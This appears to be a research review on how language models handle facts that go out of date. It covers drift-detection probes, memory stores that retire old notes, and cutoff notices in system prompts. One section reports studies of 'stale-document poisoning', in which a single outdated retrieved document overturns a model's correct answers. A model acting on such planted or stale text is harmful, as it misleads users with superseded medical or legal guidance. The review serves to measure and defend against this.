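A model given the exact end date of its training data would still have to infer which facts had changed since then. To do that, it needs some link between a fact and the period when it was true, and a rough estimate of how long facts of that kind stay true.

### Linking facts to the years when they held

Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested that link with 2,003 facts that had a definite beginning and end. Barack Obama, for instance, was president of the USA from January 20, 2009 to January 20, 2017. The team put a date in front of a question and compared the probability of the same answer under a correct date and an incorrect one:

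P(Obama | "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?") > P(Obama | "In 1998, who was the president of the USA?")

A model's win rate is the share of such comparisons in which the correct date makes the answer more probable. Guessing would give 50%, and the best five of 18 models reached 72% to 83%. Averaged over all 18, the answer was most probable for dates within the period when it was true, and its probability fell gradually for dates further before or after. So models associate facts with the periods when they were true, and this affects their answers.

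The connection is loose, though. The most consistent model, a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, ranked every correct date above every incorrect one for only 6% of the facts. This standard is strict, because a typical fact had 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates at each of three levels of detail (year, month and day), and one error among hundreds of pairs counted as failure. But some errors were large. Among facts for which a model ranked at least 95% of pairs correctly, 28% of the incorrect dates ranked above a correct one were at least the full length of the fact's validity period away from its midpoint. For Obama's presidency, that would mean a date before 2005 or after 2021. Models that ranked all of a fact's dates correctly at one level of detail also failed at another in 38% of cases, although a fact that was false throughout 1998 was also false in May 1998.

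All these facts had stopped being true before 2021, so the training text could describe the start and end of each period. The text about a current coach shows only when the job began.

### What counts as drift

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, studied facts of this open-ended kind. They say that a fact has drifted for a particular model if:

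right answer at the model's cutoff ≠ right answer at a later snapshot

The snapshot was an April 27, 2026 copy of Wikidata, a public database that records when people took and left office. The team wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts and named a year in each question. The facts covered heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. The team tested six instruction-tuned models with two to nine billion weights and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

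Suppose A coached a club until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C from then on. The team would classify answers to a question about 2026 as follows:

| The model names | Cutoff in 2022 (the fact has drifted) | Cutoff in 2024 (it hasn't) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stale recall | Anachronism |
| B | Obsolete, but right at the cutoff | Anachronism |
| C | Correct | Correct |
| D, who never coached the club | Confabulation | Other error |

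"Stale recall" here means giving an answer that was already out of date when the model's training data ended. Llama-2, which has a cutoff of September 2022, did this when it named Thomas Tuchel as the 2026 coach of Paris Saint-Germain, a job he had left before the cutoff. The same model's answer that Tom Wolf was the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 doesn't count as stale recall, because Wolf was still governor at the cutoff.

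Confabulation was the most common error on drifted facts in all six models, making up 52% to 86% of the wrong answers the team categorized. Some of the names counted as confabulations may be real office-holders missing from Wikidata. A probe could tell stale recall from confabulation with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99, though the figure for Qwen-2.5 is less reliable because that model produced only 18 stale recalls. The team calls this a provenance probe, but both kinds of answer come from the model's weights, so it may only detect whether the model has produced a name it associates with the job.

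### Detecting drift from the inside

To detect drift itself, the team trained a probe on each model's activations at the first word of its answer, using 80% of the facts for training and the rest for testing. They kept only questions about years after the cutoff, since drifted cases mostly concern later years and a probe could otherwise detect the date instead of drift. The AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.93. When the team extended the dataset to 18 kinds of fact and tested each kind with a probe trained on the other 17, the average AUROC was 0.82.

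The year in a question may still help a little. According to the paper's appendix, a question counts as drifted if the person in office in the year it asks about took over after the cutoff, so a question about 2026 is more likely to count than one about 2023. But deleting dates and other time words from the prompts only lowered the average AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88, so those words can't explain most of the result.

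Methods that look for uncertainty or error performed near chance at detecting outdated facts, with average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56. One of them, semantic entropy, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, so a model that names the same former coach every time appears perfectly reliable.

A model can be confident in a stale answer because its confidence reflects its training text. If it is sure of a coach's name, it will be just as sure the day after the club dismisses him. A check that flagged answers with entropy above the 80th percentile missed 55% of stale recalls. In 31% of stale recalls, the model was more certain than in its median correct answer.

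The gap between the two groups of methods says less about confidence than it seems to, however. Confidence methods look for wrong answers, and these small models were mostly wrong even about facts that hadn't changed. Mistral's answers about unchanged facts, for example, were correct only 16% of the time over all years. If all its answers about drifted facts were wrong, a perfect detector of wrong answers would flag every drifted fact and 84% of the unchanged ones. Its AUROC for drift would be:

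0.5 + (1 − 0.84)/2 = 0.58

No confidence method could have done much better than this, however well it detected errors. The results show that looking for errors is a poor way to find drift, at least in models that make this many errors.

Elbadry's team also argue that models encode drift separately from correctness and uncertainty, because the probes' directions are nearly perpendicular. They measured this with the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles:

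cos = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

All 12 cosines between the drift probe and the other two probes were at most 0.09 in size, with a median of 0.025. But two random directions in a space with 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so it is normal for directions to be nearly perpendicular.

The scores are better evidence. Drift scores never correlated more strongly than 0.20 with uncertainty scores or 0.12 with correctness scores. The team also removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and retrained the drift probe, and its AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. That test isn't very sensitive, because the correctness and uncertainty probes also did almost as well after the other directions were removed, even though correctness and uncertainty are clearly related. Together, the results support the modest claim that a drift probe picks up information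 that the other two probes miss.

### How could a probe detect a change the model never saw?

Suppose that a year after a model's cutoff, a club's board votes on whether to keep its coach. The model's weights are the same whichever way the vote goes, so its activations on a given prompt and the probe's score are the same too. Unless later text got into the training data, the score can only be a forecast based on what the model learned before the cutoff.

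Forecasts of whether a fact will change can be quite good. In September 2022, Tom Wolf was near the end of his second term as governor of Pennsylvania, which doesn't allow a third consecutive term. A model that had learned this could confidently predict a new governor by 2024. Similarly, a coach who has just signed a long contract is more likely to keep the job than one whose team is last in the league.

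Earlier work had found that models encode how changeable a fact is. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) compared relations that change, such as a player's club, with relations that don't, such as a place of birth. Probes on six models with about seven billion weights separated the two with 74% to 89% accuracy, on relations left out of the probes' training. A classifier given only the words of the sentence templates got 60% to 64%. The models were also less confident about changeable facts. This fits with confidence being little help to Elbadry's group, since all four of their main relations are changeable.

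The drift probe also worked better on facts with more dated evidence. For each fact, the team counted how often the office-holders' names appeared near a year or a word such as "former" in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. The AUROC was 0.95 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.78 for the quarter with the fewest. Dolma gives a rough idea of what the models' training data could have contained, though none of them was trained on it.

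The simplest forecast uses only how often a fact has changed in the past. If changes come at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance of no change in a short interval Δ is about 1 − rΔ. Multiplying these chances together for the whole time between the cutoff c and the query date t gives exp(−r(t − c)), so the chance of at least one change is:

s = 1 − exp(−r(t − c))

A company that has had five successive chairs in 20 years has an r of about 0.25 changes per year. Two years after the cutoff, its score is s = 1 − exp(−0.5) = 0.39. A club that changes coach four times in five years has an r of 0.8, and its score after two years is 0.80.

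This volatility formula needs no access to the model. It had an AUROC of 0.71 on the 92% of questions whose facts had changed at least once before the cutoff, better than every confidence method. The drift probe scored 0.91 on the same questions and also beat the formula within each kind of fact, for example by 0.92 to 0.81 for head coaches. For facts with no earlier change, the formula always gives zero and so can't rank them, but the probe still had an AUROC of 0.78.

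The probe must therefore read more than a count of past changes. But the comparison favors the probe. The formula doesn't account for term limits or how long someone has already been in office. It also uses no data from after the cutoff, whereas each probe was trained on roughly 900 to 1,600 labels that record what happened to other facts after that date. If heads of government lost office unusually often between 2023 and 2026, only the probe could have learned that.

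A fairer baseline would be trained on the same labels but given only the text of the question. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier of roughly this kind to predict whether a question's answer changes over time. Its average F1 across seven languages, weighted by class size, was 0.91, so wording alone is clearly a good predictor of whether an answer changes. How well wording predicts drift within a group of changeable facts is unknown, so it is also unclear how much of the drift probe's success depends on the model's activations.

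### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Elbadry's team tested whether the signal depends on the model or only on the question by giving identical questions to pairs of models with different cutoffs. The questions covered facts that had changed between the two cutoffs, so each fact had drifted for the earlier model but not for the later one. In every pair, the earlier model had the higher drift score in at least 97.5% of cases, even when the cutoffs were only three months apart. Because both models got the same questions, the team concludes that fixed properties of the input can't explain the difference and that the signal is specific to each model.

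That conclusion doesn't follow, because each model had its own probe, trained on its own labels. A classifier that takes only the question as input could learn from Llama-2's labels that a certain governorship has drifted, and a second could learn from Qwen-2.5's labels that it hasn't. The two would then give the same question different scores without using either model's internal states.

This matters most if the compared facts were in the probes' training data, and many of them must have been. The paper says that the facts in other tests were held out, but doesn't say so for this one. The comparison of Llama-2 with Qwen-2.5 used 985 questions. Llama-2 had 1,994 questions about years after its cutoff, so a held-out fifth would be about 400. A fifth of the entire dataset would be only 702. Unless the team rescored the questions with probes that hadn't been trained on them, most of the 985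 came from training facts. The results are also suspiciously good for a Qwen probe whose AUROC on held-out facts was 0.83.

The test therefore shows only that the probes reproduce two different sets of labels, not that the models contain different information. They might, since a model with a later cutoff could have been trained on text about a change that is missing from the earlier model's data. To find out, researchers could repeat the comparison on held-out facts and add a control probe that reads Qwen's activations but is trained on Llama-2's labels. If it predicted drift for Llama-2 as well as Llama-2's own probe does, the signal would reflect the fact itself rather than information specific to one model.

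### Does the signal affect the answer?

The team also tried to change answers by editing activations along a different direction from the probe's. They computed this steering direction from questions about heads of government, subtracting the average activations for correct answers about unchanged facts from the average for stale recalls. It shares less than 2% of its variance with the drift probe in every model.

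Adding a large amount of this direction made the outdated name less likely in all five models tested. In Llama-2, the outdated name's logit (the raw score that becomes a probability) fell by 3.50, while the current office-holder's rose by only 0.03. In the larger Gemma model, the outdated name's logit fell by 6.51 and the current one's rose by 4.04. But on questions that a model had answered correctly, the same edit lowered the correct name's logit and raised those of past office-holders in three of the five models. The direction seems to shift probability between competing names regardless of which is correct.

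Removing the direction changed none of 300 answers in Llama-2 and fewer than 10% in each of three other models, so the models hardly rely on it when they answer normally. None of these experiments tested the drift probe's own direction. Researchers could test it by exchanging values along that direction between drifted and unchanged facts, as Shih's group did for authority, and checking whether the answers change.

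Tests of whether a model uses its forecast of drift would also need to measure how often it hedges or declines to answer. A model may predict that a team's coach has changed, but its training data often won't include the new coach's name, so using the forecast should make it hedge or decline more often. A test that only tracks which name the model gives could miss this effect. For now, there is good evidence that small models encode a forecast of drift, but no evidence that they use it.

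### Looking up the riskiest answers

A developer can read the signal even if it doesn't affect the model's answers. Elbadry's group simulated a system that can look up only 20% of its answers. The table shows what share of the stale facts each method of choosing those answers would find.

| Method of choosing | Stale facts found |
|---|---|
| Random | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
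| Entropy of the answer's first token | 45% |
| Volatility formula | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

First-token entropy does surprisingly well in the simulation, given that it barely detects drift. This may be because the simulation counts stale answers rather than drifted facts in general, and a model could be somewhat less sure of an old name than of most of its other answers.

The effect on overall accuracy is smaller. When the drift probe was used to choose which facts to look up, 76.5% of final answers were correct, compared with 73.0% for entropy and 71.7% for random choice. Every lookup in the simulation returned the right answer, but real searches sometimes don't. Among facts that had never changed before the cutoff, the probe found 48% of the stale ones and entropy found 44%, so most of the probe's advantage comes from facts with a history of change. The volatility formula finds fewer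 stale facts than the probe, but it requires only a record of past changes, while the probe requires access to the model's activations.

### Do models say that an answer may be out of date?

When asked directly, many models can say whether a fact is likely to change. Pletenev and colleagues collected 4,757 questions, most of them from real users of a chat assistant, and had linguists label each one as stable or changeable. They showed 12 models ten examples and had them classify each test question with a yes or no. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, had a weighted F1 of 0.875, and GPT-4.1 had 0.807, while random answers would get 0.637. Two versions of the small Phi-3 model did worse than random. The models' uncertainty about their answers correlated only weakly with changeability (0.17 to 0.35).

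Users rarely ask whether a fact is out of date, so it matters more whether models volunteer a warning. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave models questions whose answers had probably changed since training, without asking for a caveat. A reply counted as a success if it mentioned the limits of the model's knowledge or declined to answer. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 95% of these questions, but on only 74% in a smaller sample.

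However, the questions made this easy. One asked for the "current audience score" of the "most recent season" of a television series, and Qwen 2.5 replied with the date of its last update and advised checking the website. Llama 3.1's standard chat format also puts a date in the prompt, which may have served as a reminder. Pęzik and colleagues point out that even models with search tools may not recognise that a question is time-sensitive when the wording only implies it, as in "Who coaches the club?" On one of the question sets, more accurate models tended to give fewer warnings.

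Evidence about newer models comes from Vietnam, which merged its 63 provinces into 34 on July 1, 2025. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models which province various old addresses belong to. At least 20 of them knew about the merger, in that they usually gave the new province when the question mentioned the change. But when the question mentioned neither the merger nor a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding "as of" and a recent date led most of them to give the new province, much as it did with the questions about office-holders that Hossain's team studied.

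Most answers that gave the old province didn't indicate that anything had changed, but some of Anthropic's models did better. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the old province and added a note about the change in 70% of its answers. Claude Opus 5.5 named the new province alone or first in 65%, and gave both with the old one first in another 30%. They did this even though the prompt asked for only the name. That instruction may have kept other models from mentioning the change, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason they didn't. When Phan and Nguyen removed it for three models, 95% to 100% of the answers still named only the old province.

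An old address is also a slightly odd test, since someone who mentions an abolished district may want the province it used to belong to. When the question used a ward's new name, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 put the new province first in 85% to 93% of answers. DeepSeek's model still gave only the old province for 82% of the names that had existed before the reform, so a literal reading of the question doesn't fully explain its answers.

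These notes describe a change that the models had read about in training. Warning about a change after the cutoff is a different skill, because the model has to recognise that something may have happened without knowing what. Researchers could test it by asking ordinary questions about coaches and capitals, with no date, no word like "current" and no limit on the length of the answer. A model that warned its users about 60% of the coaches and 5% of the capitals would be making a sensible forecast of which facts had changed, while one that warned them about 60% of both would be adding the warning out of habit.

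Law would be a good area for testing whether a model can tell that a fact has gone out of date, because amendments often follow no schedule. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) builds questions from German legal provisions that legislators amended after a model's cutoff, for example by changing a deadline or an amount. Each question describes a case dated after the cutoff, so a model that compared the two dates could infer that its version of the law might no longer apply.

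## What helps deployed models avoid passing off old information as current?

Developers can't retrain a model every time a fact changes, such as who coaches a club. The easiest alternative is to tell the model when its knowledge ends and how to account for that.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic publishes some of the system prompts from its chat apps. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page with the prompt in English, gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff. The app adds the current date and time to the prompt, along with instructions to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking to someone from today. If a user asks who holds an office, the model should give the latest name it has, note that it may be out of date and suggest a web search. If a user mentions an event from after May 2026, the model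 should neither confirm nor deny it without searching.

The same prompt includes news from after Opus 5's training data ended. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two other models for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls. The prompt describes the suspension, states that Opus 5 knows about it only from this notice, and includes a caution that things may have changed since. The model therefore has the information, its source, and a reason to check whether it is still current.

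Such notices fix one fact at a time. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was the current US president, because the model would otherwise deny this. He attributes the denial to the model's training cutoff combined with its knowledge that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the sentence for Claude 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extends to January 2026.

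A model's "reliable" cutoff, the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive, can fall months before its training cutoff. According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on data up to July 2025 but is most reliable up to January 2025. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives a training cutoff of July 2025 and a reliable cutoff of February 2025. Anthropic's user help page lists only the July date, so a reader could trust Haiku's answers about the five months before it, when its knowledge is less extensive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for both dates, although a model's knowledge usually thins out before its training cutoff.

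A wrong cutoff date in the system prompt can do harm. In the OpenAI forum post *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its cutoff, cited its system prompt as the source, and said it could not reliably state later facts. OpenAI's documentation gives the cutoff as August 31, 2025, and the model gave another user news from as late as June 2025 without a search. The prompt apparently made the model disclaim a year or more of real knowledge.

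OpenAI also adds the current date to prompts sent through its programming interface. Some developers object in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, presumably because the same test then runs on a different prompt each day. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that updates to its published prompts don't apply to the programming interface, so companies that build products on Claude have to write their own instructions about dates. The published prompts also cover only some of the chats with web search turned off.

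OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The February 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks rules by how easily other instructions can override them. Context alone can override the weakest kind, called guidelines. For instance, a request to talk like a pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Express uncertainty" among the guidelines. A request for only a name might therefore cancel a warning that the name could be out of date.

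Neither company reports on its pages how well these instructions work. The tests with verb tense showed that a date in the prompt does not reliably change the year a model assumes. In its prompt, Anthropic also asks the model to add a caveat "wherever its knowledge could be superseded", which the model can do only if it recognises which facts are likely to change.

### When the search finds an old document

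A web search can supply newer facts, but the age of the documents matters. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection for text relevant to a question and adds what it finds to the prompt. Models tend to follow the prompt over what they learned in training, so an old document can lead a model to give an outdated answer when it would otherwise have given a correct one.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often this happens. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. They asked models each question without a document, then again with a single line of outdated guidance and its year. The poisoning rate counts only answers that were right to begin with:

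poisoning rate = (correct answers that the outdated document overturned) / (answers that were correct without it)

On medical questions, the rate was 30% for Llama-3.1-8B and 37% for Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their own knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The lower figures are a fairer measure of the models' judgement, because a model that follows that instruction is doing what the developer asked. But a developer might well include the instruction to stop a model from ignoring its search results.

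Larger models were no safer. With the instruction, the 70-billion-parameter Llama abandoned 58 of its 64 correct medical answers. GPT-5.5 answered nearly all the medical questions correctly by itself, but abandoned 74 of its 83 correct answers when given one outdated document. Current documents corrected 97% to 100% of the errors that six open models had made without them.

An obvious remedy is to show the model the dates. To test it, the team chose 50 recommendations that had lapsed at a known time and asked about each as of two dates, one before it lapsed and one after. The document was the same both times. They then calculated:

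gap = (share of old answers while the document was valid) − (share of old answers after it lapsed)

A gap of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the date made no difference.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

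Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models have the information about time but don't use it reliably. That is a little harsh, because a document's date and today's date don't show when the guidance lapsed, so a model given only those two dates must have learned about the change in training. If the model is also given the end date, it only needs to compare two dates, which the larger models did almost perfectly. Some of the attention components involved also take part in ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers.

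Developers should therefore store the end of a document's validity wherever they know it. Often they don't, since nobody goes back to an old press release to add the day the club dismissed the coach. A rougher method is to prefer newer documents. The team tried a rule that rescored the four documents most similar to the question:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 (if the document mentions replacing earlier guidance)

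Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. With correct dates, the rule lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in tests of two models on law and medicine, but the rate was still between 53% and 61%. The formula may partly explain why the rate stayed high. In a collection that covers 30 years, a document from 2025 gains only 0.5 × 2/30 ≈ 0.03 over one from 2023, and a small difference in similarity can outweigh that. The rule helped little when documents had no dates, and it never chose the current document when the dates were wrong.

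### Why similarity can't tell an update from a repeat

Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, often keep notes between sessions, and these notes also go out of date. A typical memory store turns each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the notes whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the question's embedding.

Similarity depends on subject and wording, so a sentence that contradicts a note can resemble it more closely than one that repeats it. If an agent has the note "The service runs on port 8000", the new sentence "The service runs on port 8080" contradicts it but differs by only one digit, while "Connect to the service through port 8000" repeats the same fact in quite different words. A rule that replaced a note whenever a very similar one arrived would also merge notes that ought to stay separate.

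Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, measured cosine similarity for 98 pairs of statements. The average was 0.812 for the 22 contradictions and 0.800 for the 32 repeats. With so few pairs, that difference is too small to show that contradictions are generally more similar, but the two groups clearly overlap. Similarity separated repeats from all the other pairs with an AUROC of 0.59. Even at the best threshold, a third of the pairs classed as repeats were something else.

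### A ledger with two kinds of dates

Yadav's company makes MemStrata, a memory store that uses a fixed rule instead. It breaks a suitable statement into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "billing service", "uses" and "MySQL". It then looks for a current entry with the same subject and relation:

1. If there is none, it stores the statement as a new fact.
2. If there is one with the same object, it treats the statement as a repeat.
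3. If there is one with a different object, it closes the old entry, links it to its replacement and opens a new one.

The store keeps closed entries but leaves them out of ordinary searches. It uses a bi-temporal ledger, a design that database engineers developed decades ago. Such a ledger records when a fact was true in the world separately from when the system learned it. For example, suppose a billing service changes its database twice in a year:

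| Entry | Database | True from | True until | Recorded | Replaced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MySQL | January 10 | March 3 | January 12 | Entry 2 |
| 2 | PostgreSQL | March 3 | June 20 | March 9 | Entry 3 |
| 3 | MongoDB | June 20 | | June 21 | |

Only the third entry is current, so it gives the database the service uses now. For May 1, the "true" dates give PostgreSQL. Suppose the agent ran a MySQL command on March 5 and it failed. The service had already moved by then, but the agent didn't record the change until March 9. The recording dates show that the agent acted on a stale belief, which a single column of dates would not show.

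Yadav tested MemStrata on 90 changes to software facts, such as new function names and settings. The old and new statements were identical except for the changed value, and neither contained a date or a word like "old". When it had to answer, a small model using ordinary similarity search gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. With MemStrata, it did so 0% to 3% of the time. The two methods were about equally accurate on facts that hadn't changed, and retrieval took about two seconds with either.

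MemStrata retired the old value in about 97% of cases on these sentences, which suited the rule unusually well. On messier text, the step that extracts subject, relation and object succeeded only about 44% of the time, though Yadav set that test aside as flawed. The rule would also make a mistake if a service used two databases at once, because it would retire the first while it was still in use.

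The tests also used order of arrival in place of dates. If the agent read an April planning memo mentioning PostgreSQL on July 1, a store that relies on arrival order would mark MongoDB as outdated and PostgreSQL as current again. The ledger has columns for the real dates, but Yadav leaves their use to future work.

### How existing memory libraries handle updates

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) shows that ordinary retrieval can often avoid stale answers if the notes carry dates. Yadav argues that it can't, because it has no way to choose between two versions of a fact. *StaleBench* turns 892 changing facts from the collection that Dhingra's group built into notes that arrive in order. For example, one note lists the cyclist Peter Sagan as riding for Bora-Hansgrohe, a later one lists him as riding for TotalEnergies, and the question is which team he rides for now.

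On the 468 facts kept for testing, similarity search put an outdated note first 53% of the time. Moving the newer of the top two notes to the front raised the share of questions with a current note in first place from 46% to 93%. This didn't always help the model that had to answer from the top five notes:

| Notes given to the model | Qwen2.5-14B, no years | Qwen2.5-14B, years shown | GLM-4.6, no years | GLM-4.6, years shown |
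|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar first | 56% | 96% | 61% | 96% |
| Newer of the top two first | 33% | 96% | 68% | 94% |
| Old notes overwritten | 98% | 98% | 97% | 97% |

Without years, the notes listed two teams and gave the model no good basis for choosing between them. Reversing the order of the notes turned Qwen's 23-point loss from the reordering into a 14-point gain, so position was affecting the answer. Showing the year of each note, a small change, solved most of the problem. These models had both versions and could take the later one. Dates alone barely helped the models in Ahmed's experiment, which had a single outdated document and nothing to compare it with.

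Overwriting still roughly halved the store, from 995 notes to 467, and it doesn't rely on the answering model to choose between notes. However, it is hard to recognise when two notes concern the same fact. When every note gave a person's full name, matching exact names put the current note first for 97% of questions. When later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the figure fell to 17%. Approximate name matching, applied to both the notes and the question, raised it to 83%. This matched the result of overwriting with perfect knowledge of which notes belonged together, and it needed no extra model calls.

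Murshed also tested three existing memory libraries (Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem) and a reconstruction of a published method called ERASE on 150 of the facts. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly from the notes each system returned. The same model also made any decisions about what to store.

| Memory system | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 57% | 43% |
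| Mem0, version 0.1.118 | 72% | 50% |
| Mem0, version 2.0.11 | 63% | 58% |
| Graphiti, as installed | 59% | 43% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | 89% | 77% |
| LangMem | 83% | 60% |
| ERASE | 87% | 81% |
| Approximate name matching | 100% | 92% |

Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts as no longer valid, but its default search ignored the marks. The newer version of Mem0 no longer checks whether an incoming fact should update an old one. Neither version returns a date showing when a fact was valid, which a developer could show to the model.

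ERASE uses a model to keep, rewrite or delete the stored facts nearest to each new one. When Qwen made these decisions, ERASE sometimes deleted facts about people the new statement hadn't mentioned, and for 13% of the questions, the notes it returned contained no version of the fact. When GLM-4.6 made the decisions, accuracy on full names rose to 98%. Deletion is also a poor choice when people need the history, as in an audit. A ledger that marks old entries as closed keeps that history.

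These are results for one small answering model and short template sentences. Real conversations contain pronouns, nicknames and corrections, which the benchmark leaves out.

### What a useful warning contains

Even a good memory store will lack changes that nobody has recorded in it, so some answers need a warning. A useful warning includes the belief, the date it was last known to be true, how quickly such facts change and where to check. If asked who coaches a football club, a model might write: "In May 2026 the coach was A. This club has changed coach about every 15 months, so the name may well be out of date. The club's website lists the current staff."

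Anthropic's prompt instructs the model to state its belief, note that it may be outdated and suggest a search. It doesn't require a rate of change, and it instructs the model to mention its cutoff only when relevant. But users need both the rate and the date of the model's evidence to judge the risk that a belief is outdated. With the volatility formula from the drift experiments and 0.8 changes a year, the chance that the coach has changed after six months is 1 − exp(−0.4) = 33%. If the model's last evidence was four months older, the chance is 49%. Documents and memory stores can often supply that date. Weights generally can't, so for facts learned in training the reliable cutoff may be the best substitute, even though it makes some beliefs look more recent than they are.

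Whether to warn at all depends on the stakes. If p is the chance that the fact has changed, L the cost of acting on an old answer and c the cost of reading the warning and checking, a warning is worthwhile when:

p × L > c

If checking a name takes one minute and a wrong name wastes 20 minutes of the user's time, the model should warn the user whenever the chance that the name is wrong is above 5%. By this rule, it should warn about month-old information on who coaches a team, but not about information on a national capital that is several years old.

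A model's warnings about outdated information are of little use if it also flags too much current information. Ahmed's group had two small models label the medical guidance as current, superseded or uncertain, given its date and the date of the question. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated items superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B questioned 77 of the outdated items and only one current one. In a collection where only 10% of items were outdated, about four in five of Llama's warnings would be false, compared with about one in ten of Qwen's. Qwen may simply have distrusted older dates, which would work less well on old guidance that still holds.

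However, recognising that guidance might be outdated didn't ensure that the models gave the current answer. In a separate prompt that instructed them to follow the document, Qwen failed to give the current answer on 36 of 49 questions where it had labelled the guidance uncertain, and Llama failed on 35 of 53 where it had labelled the guidance superseded. A system that produces such labels needs to act on them, for instance by searching again or showing the label to the user.

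Letting a model decline to answer can also lose correct answers, as Yadav's 20 questions about changed settings show. With ordinary retrieval and permission to decline, the model answered only six, five of them correctly. When it had to answer all 20, it got 13 right and gave the old value for the other seven. Declining therefore prevented six stale answers but lost eight correct ones. Answering with the date of each note attached would have kept the correct answers and given the user a way to catch the stale ones.
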